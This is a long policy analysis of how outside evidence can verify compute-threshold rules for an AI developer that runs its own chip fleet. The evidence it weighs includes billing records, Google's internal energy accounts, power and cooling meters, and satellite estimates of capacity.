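# Monitoring AI Data Centers from Outside the Chip When One Firm Runs the Whole Fleet

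## What is to be verified, and by whom

Governments that want to regulate the most powerful AI systems have often tied their rules to the specialized chips that run them, because chips are easier to find and count than software, and because the amount of computation behind a system roughly indicates what it can do. To check compliance, some proposals would build meters and locks into the chips. Others would leave the chips unchanged and have outsiders read a data center's electricity, cooling, network traffic and usage records. The question here is how far outside monitoring can replace built-in meters when a single firm designs the chips, owns them and uses them for its own AI work, as Google does with its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). TPUs are accelerators, or chips built for AI computation. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs).

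The operator is the firm that runs the data center and controls its software and schedules. The verifier is the outside party that checks whether the operator keeps to a rule, without trusting its word. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) allow for the inspected party being a company or a state, and the verifier a government body or a third party. A domestic regulator faces a company with lawyers and trade secrets. Verification under a treaty is harder, because the operator's own government may be helping it cheat. Scher and Thiergart (2024) plan for this case in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

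### What the rules count

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model to produce output, as when a chatbot answers a question. Both consist mostly of simple arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of the most powerful systems of that year at about 10^25 FLOP. FLOP measures the amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is the rate at which a machine can do it.

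The best-known American threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), companies had to report on any model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data. The reports covered training plans, who held the model's parameters, how the company protected them, and the results of safety tests. A separate duty applied to anyone with a large computing cluster, which the order defined as machines in one data center, joined by networking of over 100 Gbit/s, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Owners had to disclose where such clusters were and how much computing power each one had. (All these figures were provisional, until the Secretary of Commerce set others.)

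A cluster exactly at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs fall well short of that speed, so several weeks is more realistic.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). The newer Executive Order 14409 expands oversight of frontier models only on a voluntary basis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revoked order's 10^26 threshold no longer binds anyone, but its wording is exact enough for a good test case. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, above which general-purpose models face extra obligations. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the European,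 American and voluntary British schemes all relied on figures that companies reported about themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

### Meters inside the chip

An on-chip feature is a function built into the accelerator that meters, attests to or restricts its use. Chip-level metering uses such a feature to count or log the chip's work. Ansari sorts the designs into three groups. One design, from Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors and holds a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorized computation. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100. Another design places a single "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it can monitor all instructions and data. The third and cheapest option adapts performance counters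 that the H100 already has. Ansari considers this option the weakest against a determined cheat, because the counters were designed for debugging and firmware can access them.

A large training run spreads over thousands of chips, so measuring the computation used to train a model requires combining counts from all of them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes doing this with receipts. Each guarantee processor records how much computation went into an intermediate result, such as a portion of the model's parameters, and passes that figure on with the result. A verifier can then trace the receipts back to the random numbers from which training started and add up the computation without counting the same work twice. The receipts could also include hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the training data, so that the developer could later prove which data it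 used.

One obvious way the operator could evade the count is to save a half-trained model, feed it back in as if it were ordinary outside data, and start again from zero. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a system that halts every workload at 10^26 FLOP and then imposes a three-month delay, which would slow this down but not prevent it.

Nobody has deployed such a system. Ansari rates on-chip metering as still needing research and development, and cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that it would take 18 months to four years to build, then about four more years to reach enough of the chips in use.

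### Evidence from the site

Facility-level evidence means readings and records of power, cooling, network traffic and machine use from the site, the building or the row of machines. The verifier may collect some of it with its own instrument, such as a power meter clamped on an input cable, an example from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). The operator's equipment automatically reports measurements, called telemetry, while it runs, and the operator's accounts show which teams used which machines. The electric utility also has figures, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cautions that a verifier can get them only if the utility cooperates. The same paper estimates that a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws roughly 10 megawatts around the clock, which helps explain why so many proposals begin by measuring power.

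People like off-chip monitoring because a verifier can fit meters to existing sites without any chip designer having to change a product. If verification relies on on-chip features instead, a flaw in the silicon may be impossible to repair without replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Unlike a power meter on a cable, on-chip mechanisms can give whoever holds their cryptographic keys control over the chips. An on-chip meter has to sign its reports with a secret key, or the verifier could not tell a real report from a forgery. Scher and Thiergart point out that if a chip attests to its own location, anyone who extracts its key can fake that location. If a chip also needs licenses to keep running, whoever signs the licenses can shut down other people's computers. Secure boot, which restricts a chip to approved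 system software, normally leaves the approval to the company that sells the chip. With Google's TPUs, that company is also the operator. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer the approval to a verifier, but the verifier would then hold the key and could decide which system software the chips run.

The same working paper offers the most useful classification of the alternatives, dividing verification into six layers under three headings. One layer consists of on-chip features. Two use off-chip devices: network taps, which copy data passing along a network link for analysis, and analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power. The other three depend on personnel, through whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. According to the paper, each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully built, but an operator could probably get around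 the on-chip and off-chip layers until research has advanced substantially.

"Off-chip" in this scheme is broader than "facility-level" because it includes sensors attached to individual chips. The analog layer also relies on re-execution, which means rerunning a sample of the declared work (the computation that the operator tells the verifier it is running) to see whether it gives the declared result. That check would probably need a trusted cluster, a small set of computers, secured by both sides, for the verifier's analysis. Usage accounts are part of the operator's declarations, which the layers exist to check, so they are not a layer themselves.

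### One firm's fleet

In a self-operated fleet, one firm owns, runs and uses the chips, so there is no separate cloud provider. When a developer rents capacity, the cloud provider keeps records of what the developer used.

Google fits the description well. It trained Gemini 3 Pro on TPUs, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, and Google DeepMind (2026) lists the same hardware for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model from July 2026. The infrastructure that trains these models also powers all of the company's products, according to Google (2025). A reading from one of its buildings may therefore mix AI training with many other workloads.

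The fleet's boundaries are unclear, however. Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses Nvidia GPUs as well as TPUs, and it leases some data centers while building most of them itself. Outside customers also use TPUs, which for years they could only rent through Google Cloud (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The AI developer Anthropic has arranged to use up to a million on those terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic signs deal with Google Cloud to expand TPU chip capacity*. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that Google has more recently begun selling systems into customers' own data centers and selling TPUs through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. "Google's TPUs" and "the computing that Google does" are therefore different sets, and a verifier has to settle which of them a rule covers before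 installing any meters.

### Five things to verify

A verifier might want to establish any of five facts about a fleet.

*Capacity* is the greatest rate at which a site's computing hardware could compute. If the site holds n₁ accelerators with a peak rate of p₁ FLOP/s, n₂ with a peak rate of p₂, and so on, its capacity is C = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … . The old American rule on clusters was based mainly on capacity.

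*Quantity* is how much computation the hardware performed. Over a period of length T, it is Q = u × C × T, where C is peak capacity and u is the average share of that capacity in use. Since u cannot exceed 1, quantity is at most C × T, but capacity alone does not determine it.

*Kind* is whether the computation was training or inference. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) distinguishes kind from quantity, which is how much computation ran, and addresses only quantity.

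*Identity* covers which model the computation produced or served, which data the computation used, and which tests the model underwent. Rules on safety testing depend on it because, as Scher and Thiergart note, a test result is of little use unless the tested model is the one the developer trained or released.

*Coverage* means the operator has not left out any site or run. Baker and colleagues split it into two problems: undeclared uses of known data centers, and hardware the verifier does not know about.

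Suppose a site with a capacity of exactly 10^20 operations per second runs for 90 days at an assumed 40% of its maximum. It performs about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. Those could be three training runs, each just over the American reporting threshold of 10^26, or thirty-one runs of 10^25, none of them reportable, or three months of answering users' questions. Capacity and quantity are the same in every case, so a verifier who knows only those two can't distinguish between them. Now suppose the firm splits a run of 1.2 × 10^26 evenly between this site and another. Each site contributes only 6 × 10^25, so a verifier who looks at either one alone sees nothing above the threshold. To enforce the reporting rule, the verifier therefore needs quantity, kind, coverage, and enough of identity to know which operations went into the same model.

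### The argument for substitution

The case for using facility-level evidence in place of chip-level metering rests on four premises:

1. The readings do not depend on trusting the operator.
2. They settle the fact that the rule is about.
3. The operator cannot cheaply change the readings without changing that fact.
4. They cover the whole fleet.

If all four hold, the verifier can do without a meter in the chip.

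Kimpson and colleagues defend the first premise, arguing that on-chip logs, network taps and staff interviews all require trust in the operator's hardware or staff, whereas a physical measurement from outside does not. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about taps, provided that both sides vet the devices. For the second premise, Wasil and colleagues suggest that a reasonably accurate figure for the energy reaching a data center should give a reasonable estimate of the FLOP performed there, though they add that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

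The third premise concerns whether an operator would lose more by deceiving the verifier than it would gain from the violation. Any operator can alter a power reading by switching on heaters or inserting pauses, but Kimpson and colleagues argue that disguising a training run always makes it slower, less efficient at learning, or both. The fourth premise relies on meters being easy to retrofit. If a meter can go on any cable, meters can in principle go on all of them, including those in leased buildings and those that feed Nvidia chips rather than TPUs.

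The argument has to succeed separately for each of the five goals, since a reading that establishes capacity may not establish identity. It also has to compare monitoring from outside the chip with chip-level metering, which must meet the same four conditions. In a self-operated fleet, a chip-level meter starts at a disadvantage on the first condition because the operator designed the chip.

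## Billing and usage records when the operator is its own customer

The easiest evidence for a verifier to obtain is the usage records the operator already keeps. A company with hundreds of thousands of accelerators has to track which team is using which machines, if only to decide who gets the next batch. If those records were trustworthy, they would directly show how much computation the company ran, and reveal a good deal about what kind it was, without new instruments.

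Whether billing and usage data are trustworthy depends mostly on who produced them. A record is data that the operator's own systems generate and the operator hands over, while a measurement is a reading from an instrument that the verifier controls. Schneider and Mattia (2024) explain in *Carbon accounting in the Cloud* that Google samples its machines' power draw every five minutes. These samples are measurements for Google's engineers, but a verifier who receives them in a file from Google has only a record, since Google could have changed the file before sending it.

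### What cloud providers know about their customers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how a government could regulate AI developers through the companies that rent them computing power. Cloud providers would act as intermediaries, much as banks do in enforcing money-laundering rules. They would protect customers' models and data from theft, keep records of who used how much computing, verify what customers claim about their work, and cut off customers who break the rules. Providers already collect most of the necessary data as part of billing and maintenance.

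| Data | Examples | Can a cloud customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, IP addresses | Much of it |
| Billing | Hardware requested, hours of use | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster | Power consumption, traffic between machines | Partly, by altering the workload, probably at a cost in performance |
| Single machine | How busy the accelerators and their memory are | Partly, probably at a similar cost |
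| Content of the work | Code, training data, settings | Providers do not normally inspect it |

A provider can use the billing row alone to estimate the largest amount of computation a customer could have done. The estimate is Q = u × C × T, where the invoice gives the capacity C and the time T, and the provider assumes a utilization rate u. The more technical rows can refine the estimate, and Heim and colleagues think those rows would also let a provider tell large-scale training from large-scale inference. The provider would have to look at the customer's code and data, or rely on security features in the chips, to learn which data went into a model or whether a developer ran a particular safety test.

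Much of the American case for these roles rested on Executive Order 14110. The order directed providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models, and the Department of Commerce proposed rules to implement this. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the record-keeping to domestic developers and add verification and enforcement duties. The order's revocation removed the framework they had planned to build on. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) still treat the cloud provider as a possible monitor of its tenants.

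In every row of the table, the customer is the one with something to hide, and the provider holds the data. When Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, it is both customer and provider, so it holds the data on anything it might want to hide.

### Why an invoice is evidence

A chip-hour is one accelerator in use, or reserved for a user, for one hour. Suppose a cloud provider bills a developer for a million chip-hours. The developer has a reason to dispute the bill if it received only 900,000, and the provider has a reason to find its mistake if it supplied 1.1 million, since it failed to charge for 100,000. These incentives keep the figure roughly right even if neither side cares about AI regulation. The payment also leaves records in the customer's books and at its bank, so the provider would need the customer's help to forge the invoice later.

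The check covers only what the customer pays for. Customers can reserve machines for months and pay whether or not they use the chips. Neither party has a commercial reason to record whether the hours went into training or inference. Many outside customers don't buy chip time at all. Google Cloud's revenue comes from subscriptions as well as fees based on consumption, according to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*. A company that subscribes to Google's office software pays for seats, and the chip-hours behind those seats appear only in Google's own accounts.

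An invoice is also weaker evidence when the two sides want the same thing. Heim and colleagues warn of unusually strong incentives for false reporting where the provider and the AI developer are one firm or close partners, since both gain from rapid progress. They name Google as an example of a company that builds data centers for its own products. Their remedies include more outside scrutiny, whistleblower schemes, and rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. They also insist that a firm must not escape its duties by classifying its use as internal. That seems right as a rule about who has to report, but when Google is its own customer, there is still no separate party that would lose money if the records were wrong.

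### Google's internal accounts

A verifier would still want Google's accounts because they are so detailed. Schneider and Mattia, who work at Google, describe how the company divides its data centers' electricity use among its products, mainly to report carbon emissions to cloud customers. The division is complicated for ordinary servers, which several teams often share. It is simpler for AI machines because nearly every one is dedicated, meaning that a single group within Google controls it. An internal tag identifies the group, and Google assigns that group all the power the machine would draw while idle. For each hour, Google divides any power above that level among the machine's users, and an AI machine frequently has only one.

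The energy figures for Google's Gemini chatbot build on this system. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated the energy used by a typical text prompt to the Gemini app. They listed every model that serves the app, including the small ones that rank answers or route prompts. They matched each model to its job IDs, which label sets of computations, and to the machines assigned to those jobs. For each machine, they had the power drawn at its power supply, the hours it was assigned to a job, and the share of those hours it was idle. They added the data center's overhead and divided by the number of prompts, which gave 0.24 watt-hours for the median prompt in May 2025.

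So Google can connect a job to particular machines, hours and amounts of energy, which is almost exactly what a verifier of quantity would ask for. The study left out training, but its method would need little change to include it. For a verifier, the method's weak point is the first step, in which Google decides which models and jobs belong to the Gemini app. A training job labeled as a serving job would be counted in the total for prompts. The machine tag doesn't help much either, because it identifies a group of staff rather than a kind of work, and a group responsible for AI infrastructure might run both training and inference.

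Some of the accounts are also less detailed than they appear. When one team at Google runs a service that others use, the company reassigns the service's energy to those users. For roughly a third of this energy, Google has no direct data on who used which resources, so it divides the energy in proportion to internal charges. Schneider and Mattia give the example of an advertising team that pays $1,000 to a storage service on a day when the service takes in $10,000. Google then assigns the advertising team 10% of the service's energy at every location, regardless of where the team's data were stored. This is reasonable for a carbon report but much less useful to a verifier trying to match a building's accounts to its electricity meter.

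Google calls the system behind these charges its Resource Economy. It gives teams cost figures for their own financial decisions, and it could provide a weak version of the check that an invoice provides. A mislabeled job shows how weak that check would be. Suppose Google trains a model on 5,000 TPUs for 720 hours, or 3.6 million chip-hours, but records the job as serving the Gemini app.

If this is an honest mistake, someone will probably catch it, because the team that runs the app will see its costs jump and complain. Such complaints are likely because computing capacity is scarce. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript*, chief executive Sundar Pichai says he expects supply to stay constrained throughout 2026.

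If management wants the job recorded under the wrong heading, the complaint won't get the record corrected. Management can raise the app team's budget to cover the charge, and the company's total spending, electricity bill and number of chips stay the same. If Google had instead added the 3.6 million chip-hours to an outside customer's invoice, at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the customer would have been charged an extra $7.2 million for machines it never used and would have refused to pay.

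### What the financial auditors check

Alphabet's published accounts at least partly separate model development from other uses of its machines. *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* says Alphabet manages its technical infrastructure centrally and charges the cost to its business segments "generally based on usage, headcount, or revenue". Charges based on headcount or revenue don't show who used the machines. Alphabet reports the computing costs of developing its general AI models outside the segments, under Alphabet-level activities. That category also includes researchers' pay and corporate philanthropy, so nobody could work out chip-hours from the published total.

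Outside accountants examine the systems that produce these figures. According to Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K*, Ernst & Young audited the company's internal control over financial reporting as of December 31, 2025. Such an audit is meant to give reasonable assurance that the financial statements are right, and a sum that matters greatly to an AI regulator can be trivial to an investor. For example, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the old American reporting threshold, needs about 69 million chip-hours on chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $139 million. Google Services, the segment that includes Search and YouTube, made an operating profit of $40.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Moving the whole cost into that segment would change its profit for the quarter by about a third of one percent and would not change Alphabet's total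 profit, so a financial auditor would have little reason to pursue it.

An AI verifier could hire the same accountants to check job labels instead of dollar amounts. The accountants would have to trace a sample of jobs from the accounts back to the machines, where the data would again come from Google's software.

### Chip counters are records too

Accelerators have their own counters, which report how busy the chip is, how much memory it is using and how much power it draws. A monitor might use these readings instead of accounting records. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine such readings from Nvidia GPUs once per second and used them to distinguish training from other work. They also describe two possible ways to cheat, which are the most important part of their paper for deciding whether to trust this method.

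One case is a cloud tenant who rents GPUs and disguises training as something else. The tenant controls the programs it runs but not the operating system or the hardware. The cloud provider can therefore read the counters through software the tenant cannot touch, and treat them as a measurement.

The other cheat is a hardware operator, who runs the machines and wants to hide training from an outside regulator. It controls all of the software, including the program that collects the readings, so it can report any numbers it likes. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that their method works against this cheat only if the hardware guarantees three things. The operator must be unable to tamper with the counter values as the monitoring program reads them. The chip must sign the readings with a key rooted in the hardware, in a way that stops the operator from replaying old readings from an innocent job.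 The machine must also be able to prove that it is running the genuine monitoring program rather than one that labels everything as inference. All three are on-chip features or depend on them. Without these guarantees, counter readings from a self-operated fleet are only the operator's own records, even if they originate on or near the chip.

A TPU fleet is even harder to monitor than the second case. A verifier might rely on Nvidia to protect the counters on its GPUs from the operator, but Google would have to design that protection against itself because it both designs and operates the TPUs.

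A cheaper way to make counters more credible is to compare them with a measurement the operator doesn't control. Rahman and Tajdari did this for 49 workloads on a desktop computer, checking the power that the GPU reported against a smart plug at the wall. A verifier could do the same with a meter on a row of machines, although a match would confirm the power readings but not the other counters.

### What an auditor can still reconcile

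Self-reported accounts become more useful when they have to agree with figures from elsewhere. Every chip-hour in a fleet must have gone somewhere, so over any period

installed chip-hours = billed to outsiders + product inference + model development + idle time and repairs.

The auditor can check the left side against purchases. Google designs its TPUs but pays other companies to manufacture them, so each delivery has an invoice from an outside supplier. If the accounts list 90,000 chips and the suppliers delivered 100,000, the auditor can ask about the missing 10,000. Over a 720-hour month, those chips would provide 7.2 million chip-hours, enough for about 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

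The auditor can confirm the hours sold to outside customers with the customers who paid for them. The verifier can check claimed idle time by metering electricity itself, because idle chips should not draw full power. A large claim of idle time would also be hard to reconcile with what Alphabet tells investors about scarce capacity. No outside party can confirm how Alphabet divides its own hours between product inference and model development.

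To see how much this matters, consider an invented fleet of 100,000 chips over 720 hours, giving 72 million chip-hours. Google bills 30 million to outside customers and books 25 million as product inference. That leaves 17 million. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a chip-hour is worth 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, and the remainder comes to

17 × 10^6 × 1.44 × 10^18 ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is the most compute the firm could have used for training if the figures under the other two headings are right. Some of it will have gone to failed experiments, repairs and idle time. The estimate is also proportional to the assumed chip speed, so it would be 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP if the chips sustained 6 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

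Suppose that 5 million of the product-inference hours were actually training. The remainder rises to 22 million hours, or 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If all 25 million product-inference hours were training, it rises to 42 million hours, or 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The true figure could therefore be two and a half times what the accounts imply, with no discrepancy in purchases or outside invoices and probably no striking one in total electricity use.

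Even so, if the outside invoices are genuine, the verifier knows that this fleet cannot have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP within the month, even if the internal labels are false. Such a run would have needed nearly all 72 million hours, and the invoices account for 30 million of them. A rule with a high threshold can therefore tolerate a lot of mislabeling over a short period. The protection weakens over longer periods, as the following table shows for the same fleet with the same split every month.

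| Length of period | FLOP in the unassigned hours | FLOP if all product inference was training | Share of product-inference hours that must be false to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.4 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 | Out of reach |
| 2 months | 4.9 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 71% |
| 3 months | 7.3 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 25% |
| 4 months | 9.8 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 1.4% |

To hide a reportable run over two months, the operator would have to falsify most of its inference accounts, which would involve many people. Over four months, an error of one or two percent is enough to hide one, and honest bookkeeping might well be that inaccurate. From the fifth month on, the unassigned hours alone exceed the threshold, so the accounts can no longer rule out a reportable run even if every label is correct. With the European threshold of 10^25, the unassigned hours exceed it in the first month.

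Invoices to outside customers can also mislead, because a firm could bill training hours to a customer it controls or to a partner willing to run the job on its behalf. Alphabet, for example, owns Google and many other companies, including the health company Verily and the self-driving-car company Waymo. If Google Cloud invoiced one of these, the seller and the customer would have largely the same owner. The auditor should subtract only the hours of customers who would object to a false bill, and treat the rest like internal use.

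The best remaining test of the inference hours is to compare them with the amount of service users received. If each chip, with its share of the host computer and cooling, draws one kilowatt, five million chip-hours consume 5 gigawatt-hours. That is enough to answer about 21 billion median prompts at 0.24 watt-hours each. If Google says those hours went to the Gemini app, it should be able to point to roughly that many prompts, and outside estimates of the app's traffic could show whether the claim is absurd.

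This check can catch a crude lie, but it is hard to make precise. Some prompts take far more energy than the median, and Gemini models do a lot of work outside the Gemini app, for instance in Search and advertising. Elsworth and colleagues also found that the energy per prompt had fallen by a factor of 33 in a single year, mostly through improvements to the models. Their estimate dropped from 0.24 watt-hours per prompt to 0.10 when they counted the accelerators alone and sampled the most efficient data centers. An operator with surplus inference hours to explain could attribute them to longer answers, a less efficient model or a broader definition of serving, and the verifier would need Google's own telemetry to check the explanation.

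## Capacity: how much computing hardware a site can run

To reconcile a firm's chip-hours, an auditor has to know how many chips the firm has installed. The auditor can check that number against suppliers' invoices and the electricity supply to each site. Every working chip draws power, so a site's supply limits how many chips can run there at once. This limit applies to hardware in use, whatever its workload.

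### From megawatts to chips

Some of a site's electricity never reaches the computers, because pumps, fans and chillers use it or because it turns into heat in transformers and wiring. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) describes this overhead. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, define it as the facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity that its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.1, a site has to take in 1.1 MW for every megawatt that reaches the computers. The number of chips a site can run is therefore

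N = P / (PUE × p),

where P is the site's power supply and p is the power each chip needs, including its share of the host computer, memory, fans and networking. For a 100 MW site with a PUE of 1.1 and 1.5 kW per chip,

N = 100,000 kW / (1.1 × 1.5 kW) ≈ 60,600 chips.

If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the site performs 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 48 days.

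The PUE in this calculation usually comes from the operator. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes how the research group estimates the size of AI data centers for a public database. Cooling uses the most power on hot days, so capacity should be calculated with the PUE at peak load, not the average. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. An operator that ran at 1.1 but declared 1.4 could hide the power for about 13,000 chips at the example site.

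A verifier can avoid this problem by metering the cables that feed the computing halls. It could also assume a PUE of 1, the lowest possible value. That gives a ceiling of 66,700 chips, only 10% above the original estimate, and the operator can't lower it by exaggerating its overhead.

### Rated power and measured power

The power per chip is harder to determine, because servers usually draw less than the rated maximum that manufacturers publish. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They used it to train an image classifier, train a language model and run a stress test. The server was rated at 10.2 kW but peaked at about 8.4 kW. Its median draw was 7.92 kW while training the language model and 4.68 or 6.26 kW while training the image classifier,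 depending on how many images it processed at a time. It drew 1.86 kW when idle.

The example's 1.5 kW per chip is close to the rated figure for an H100. One eighth of the rated 10.2 kW is 1.28 kW, and Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, for a total of 1.45 kW. If the chips draw less than their rating, the same supply can run more of them. Scaling by the measured peak raises the estimate to 73,600 chips. Newkirk and colleagues combined the Brookhaven data with measurements from larger clusters and found that even demanding jobs averaged no more than 76% of rated power. Scaling by 76% would raise the estimate to 79,700 chips.

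| Assumption about the 100 MW site | Chips it can run | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| PUE 1.1 and 1.5 kW per chip | 60,600 | 48 |
| PUE 1.4 instead of 1.1 | 47,600 | 61 |
| Power per chip 18% lower, as in the measured peak | 73,600 | 39 |
| Power per chip 24% lower, as in the measured averages | 79,700 | 36 |
| Chips twice as fast for the same power | 60,600 | 24 |

Using rated power underestimates how many chips a site could hold, which is the dangerous kind of error for a verifier that wants an upper limit. Whether the extra chips are there depends on how tightly the operator fills its racks. Brookhaven supplies 70 kW to racks holding five of these servers, which have a combined rating of 51 kW. Latif and colleagues concluded that a sixth server would fit without reducing the intended safety margin.

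Commercial operators that mostly run inference have a reason to pack their racks even more tightly. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training at its peaks left only about 3% of the available power unused, while inference left about 21%. An operator that managed power carefully could add roughly 30% more inference servers to the same supply with little loss of speed. Such a site might hold more chips than it could use for training at full power.

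A meter reading doesn't show how many chips are present, because an idle H100, with its share of the server, draws only about 0.23 kW, and a switched-off chip draws nothing. The highest reading over several months gives a minimum for the site's capacity. The maximum comes from the rating of the equipment that brings in the power, such as cables and transformers, which an inspector can read off the nameplate.

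The last row of the table matters most for a self-operated fleet. Researchers outside Nvidia can buy an H100 server and measure it, as the Brookhaven team did. Google knows how much power its TPU servers draw and how fast they run, but a verifier has much less information. To fill the gap, Epoch AI estimates the power of non-Nvidia servers by multiplying the chip's power by 1.74, a factor it derives from the specifications of an Nvidia system.

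The best remedy is for the verifier to put its own meter on a few racks it picks at random and have the operator run a demanding job on them. Calibrating against such measurements can make power estimates more accurate. Newkirk and colleagues found that estimates based on rated power were off from measured consumption by 27–37%, while a model they had fitted to measurements was off by about 11%.

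### Heat as a second reading

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. The cooling system has to remove the heat as quickly as the computers produce it, so a verifier can also estimate their power from the coolant. In a water-cooled site,

heat removed per second = water flow × heat capacity of water × temperature rise.

It takes about 4,186 joules to warm a kilogram of water by one kelvin (K), which is the same as one degree Celsius. To carry away 100 MW with a temperature rise of 10 K, the site has to pump

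100,000,000 / (4,186 × 10) ≈ 2,400 kg of water per second,

enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in about 17 minutes.

Nuclear inspectors already use this method. Fishman (2024) explains how to estimate the core power of the McMaster Nuclear Reactor, a 5 MW research reactor, from only the flow of its cooling water and the water's inlet and outlet temperatures. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has an instrument for this, the advanced thermohydraulic power monitor. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, it records the temperature and flow in a research reactor's primary cooling loop and calculates the power and total energy. Inspectors compare the result with what the operator declared. Because the method doesn't rely on radiation, it still works when the operator rearranges the core.

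The IAEA also uses these readings to estimate how much plutonium a reactor has produced and to decide how often to inspect it, according to the IAEA's *Verifying the Research*. To avoid relying on the operator's word for the temperatures, the agency keeps the electronics of its unattended monitors in cabinets that reveal tampering, gives them backup power, and has independent experts look for weaknesses. Monitors at data centers would need similar protection, because with a temperature rise of only 10 K, an operator that shifted one thermometer's reading by 1 K would change the apparent power by 10%.

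A verifier could confirm the 100 MW very accurately and still be badly wrong about capacity, because a given amount of heat doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of computing. Inspectors who know a reactor's design can estimate plutonium from heat because splitting a uranium atom always releases roughly the same amount. But the performance of AI chips per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year, according to an estimate cited by Scher and Thiergart. A site that replaced its chips with ones two years newer could give off the same heat and compute about two and a half times as fast.

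Cooling data are therefore most useful for checking a doubtful electricity meter. Suppose the meter shows 100 MW but a hidden cable brings in another 50 MW. The computers would then need about 3,600 kg of cooling water per second instead of 2,400, and the verifier could detect the difference unless the operator had also built a hidden cooling loop.

Coolant readings show almost nothing about rapid changes in power. Training often makes power rise and fall about once a second, but the water smooths out these swings. If the cooling loop held 500 metric tons of water, an extra 20 MW for half a second would warm it by only about 0.005 K. A verifier looking for these swings would have to measure electrical power instead.

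### Estimating capacity from above

Cooling equipment is also useful because much of it sits outdoors, which lets Epoch AI estimate the capacity of sites it has never entered. Its analysts search satellite images for large buildings with rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units, and measure the fans. They then convert these figures into cooling capacity, using a statistical model that Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. Finally, they divide by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get the power of the computing hardware, and divide that by the power per chip to get the number of chips.

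One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimated the building's cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to almost exactly the same capacity.

Most sites don't have such a good check. Based on the product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. Where it had a reference figure from another source, such as the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the reference data, so this comparison isn't an independent test. Epoch AI also says that 80% of its estimates of computing power should be within a factor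 of 1.4 of the truth. At the example site, that range would run from about 43,000 to 85,000 chips.

The method can also fail badly. Epoch AI first estimated the capacity of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because its analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data center can house tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside, so the model can't be used to estimate its capacity.

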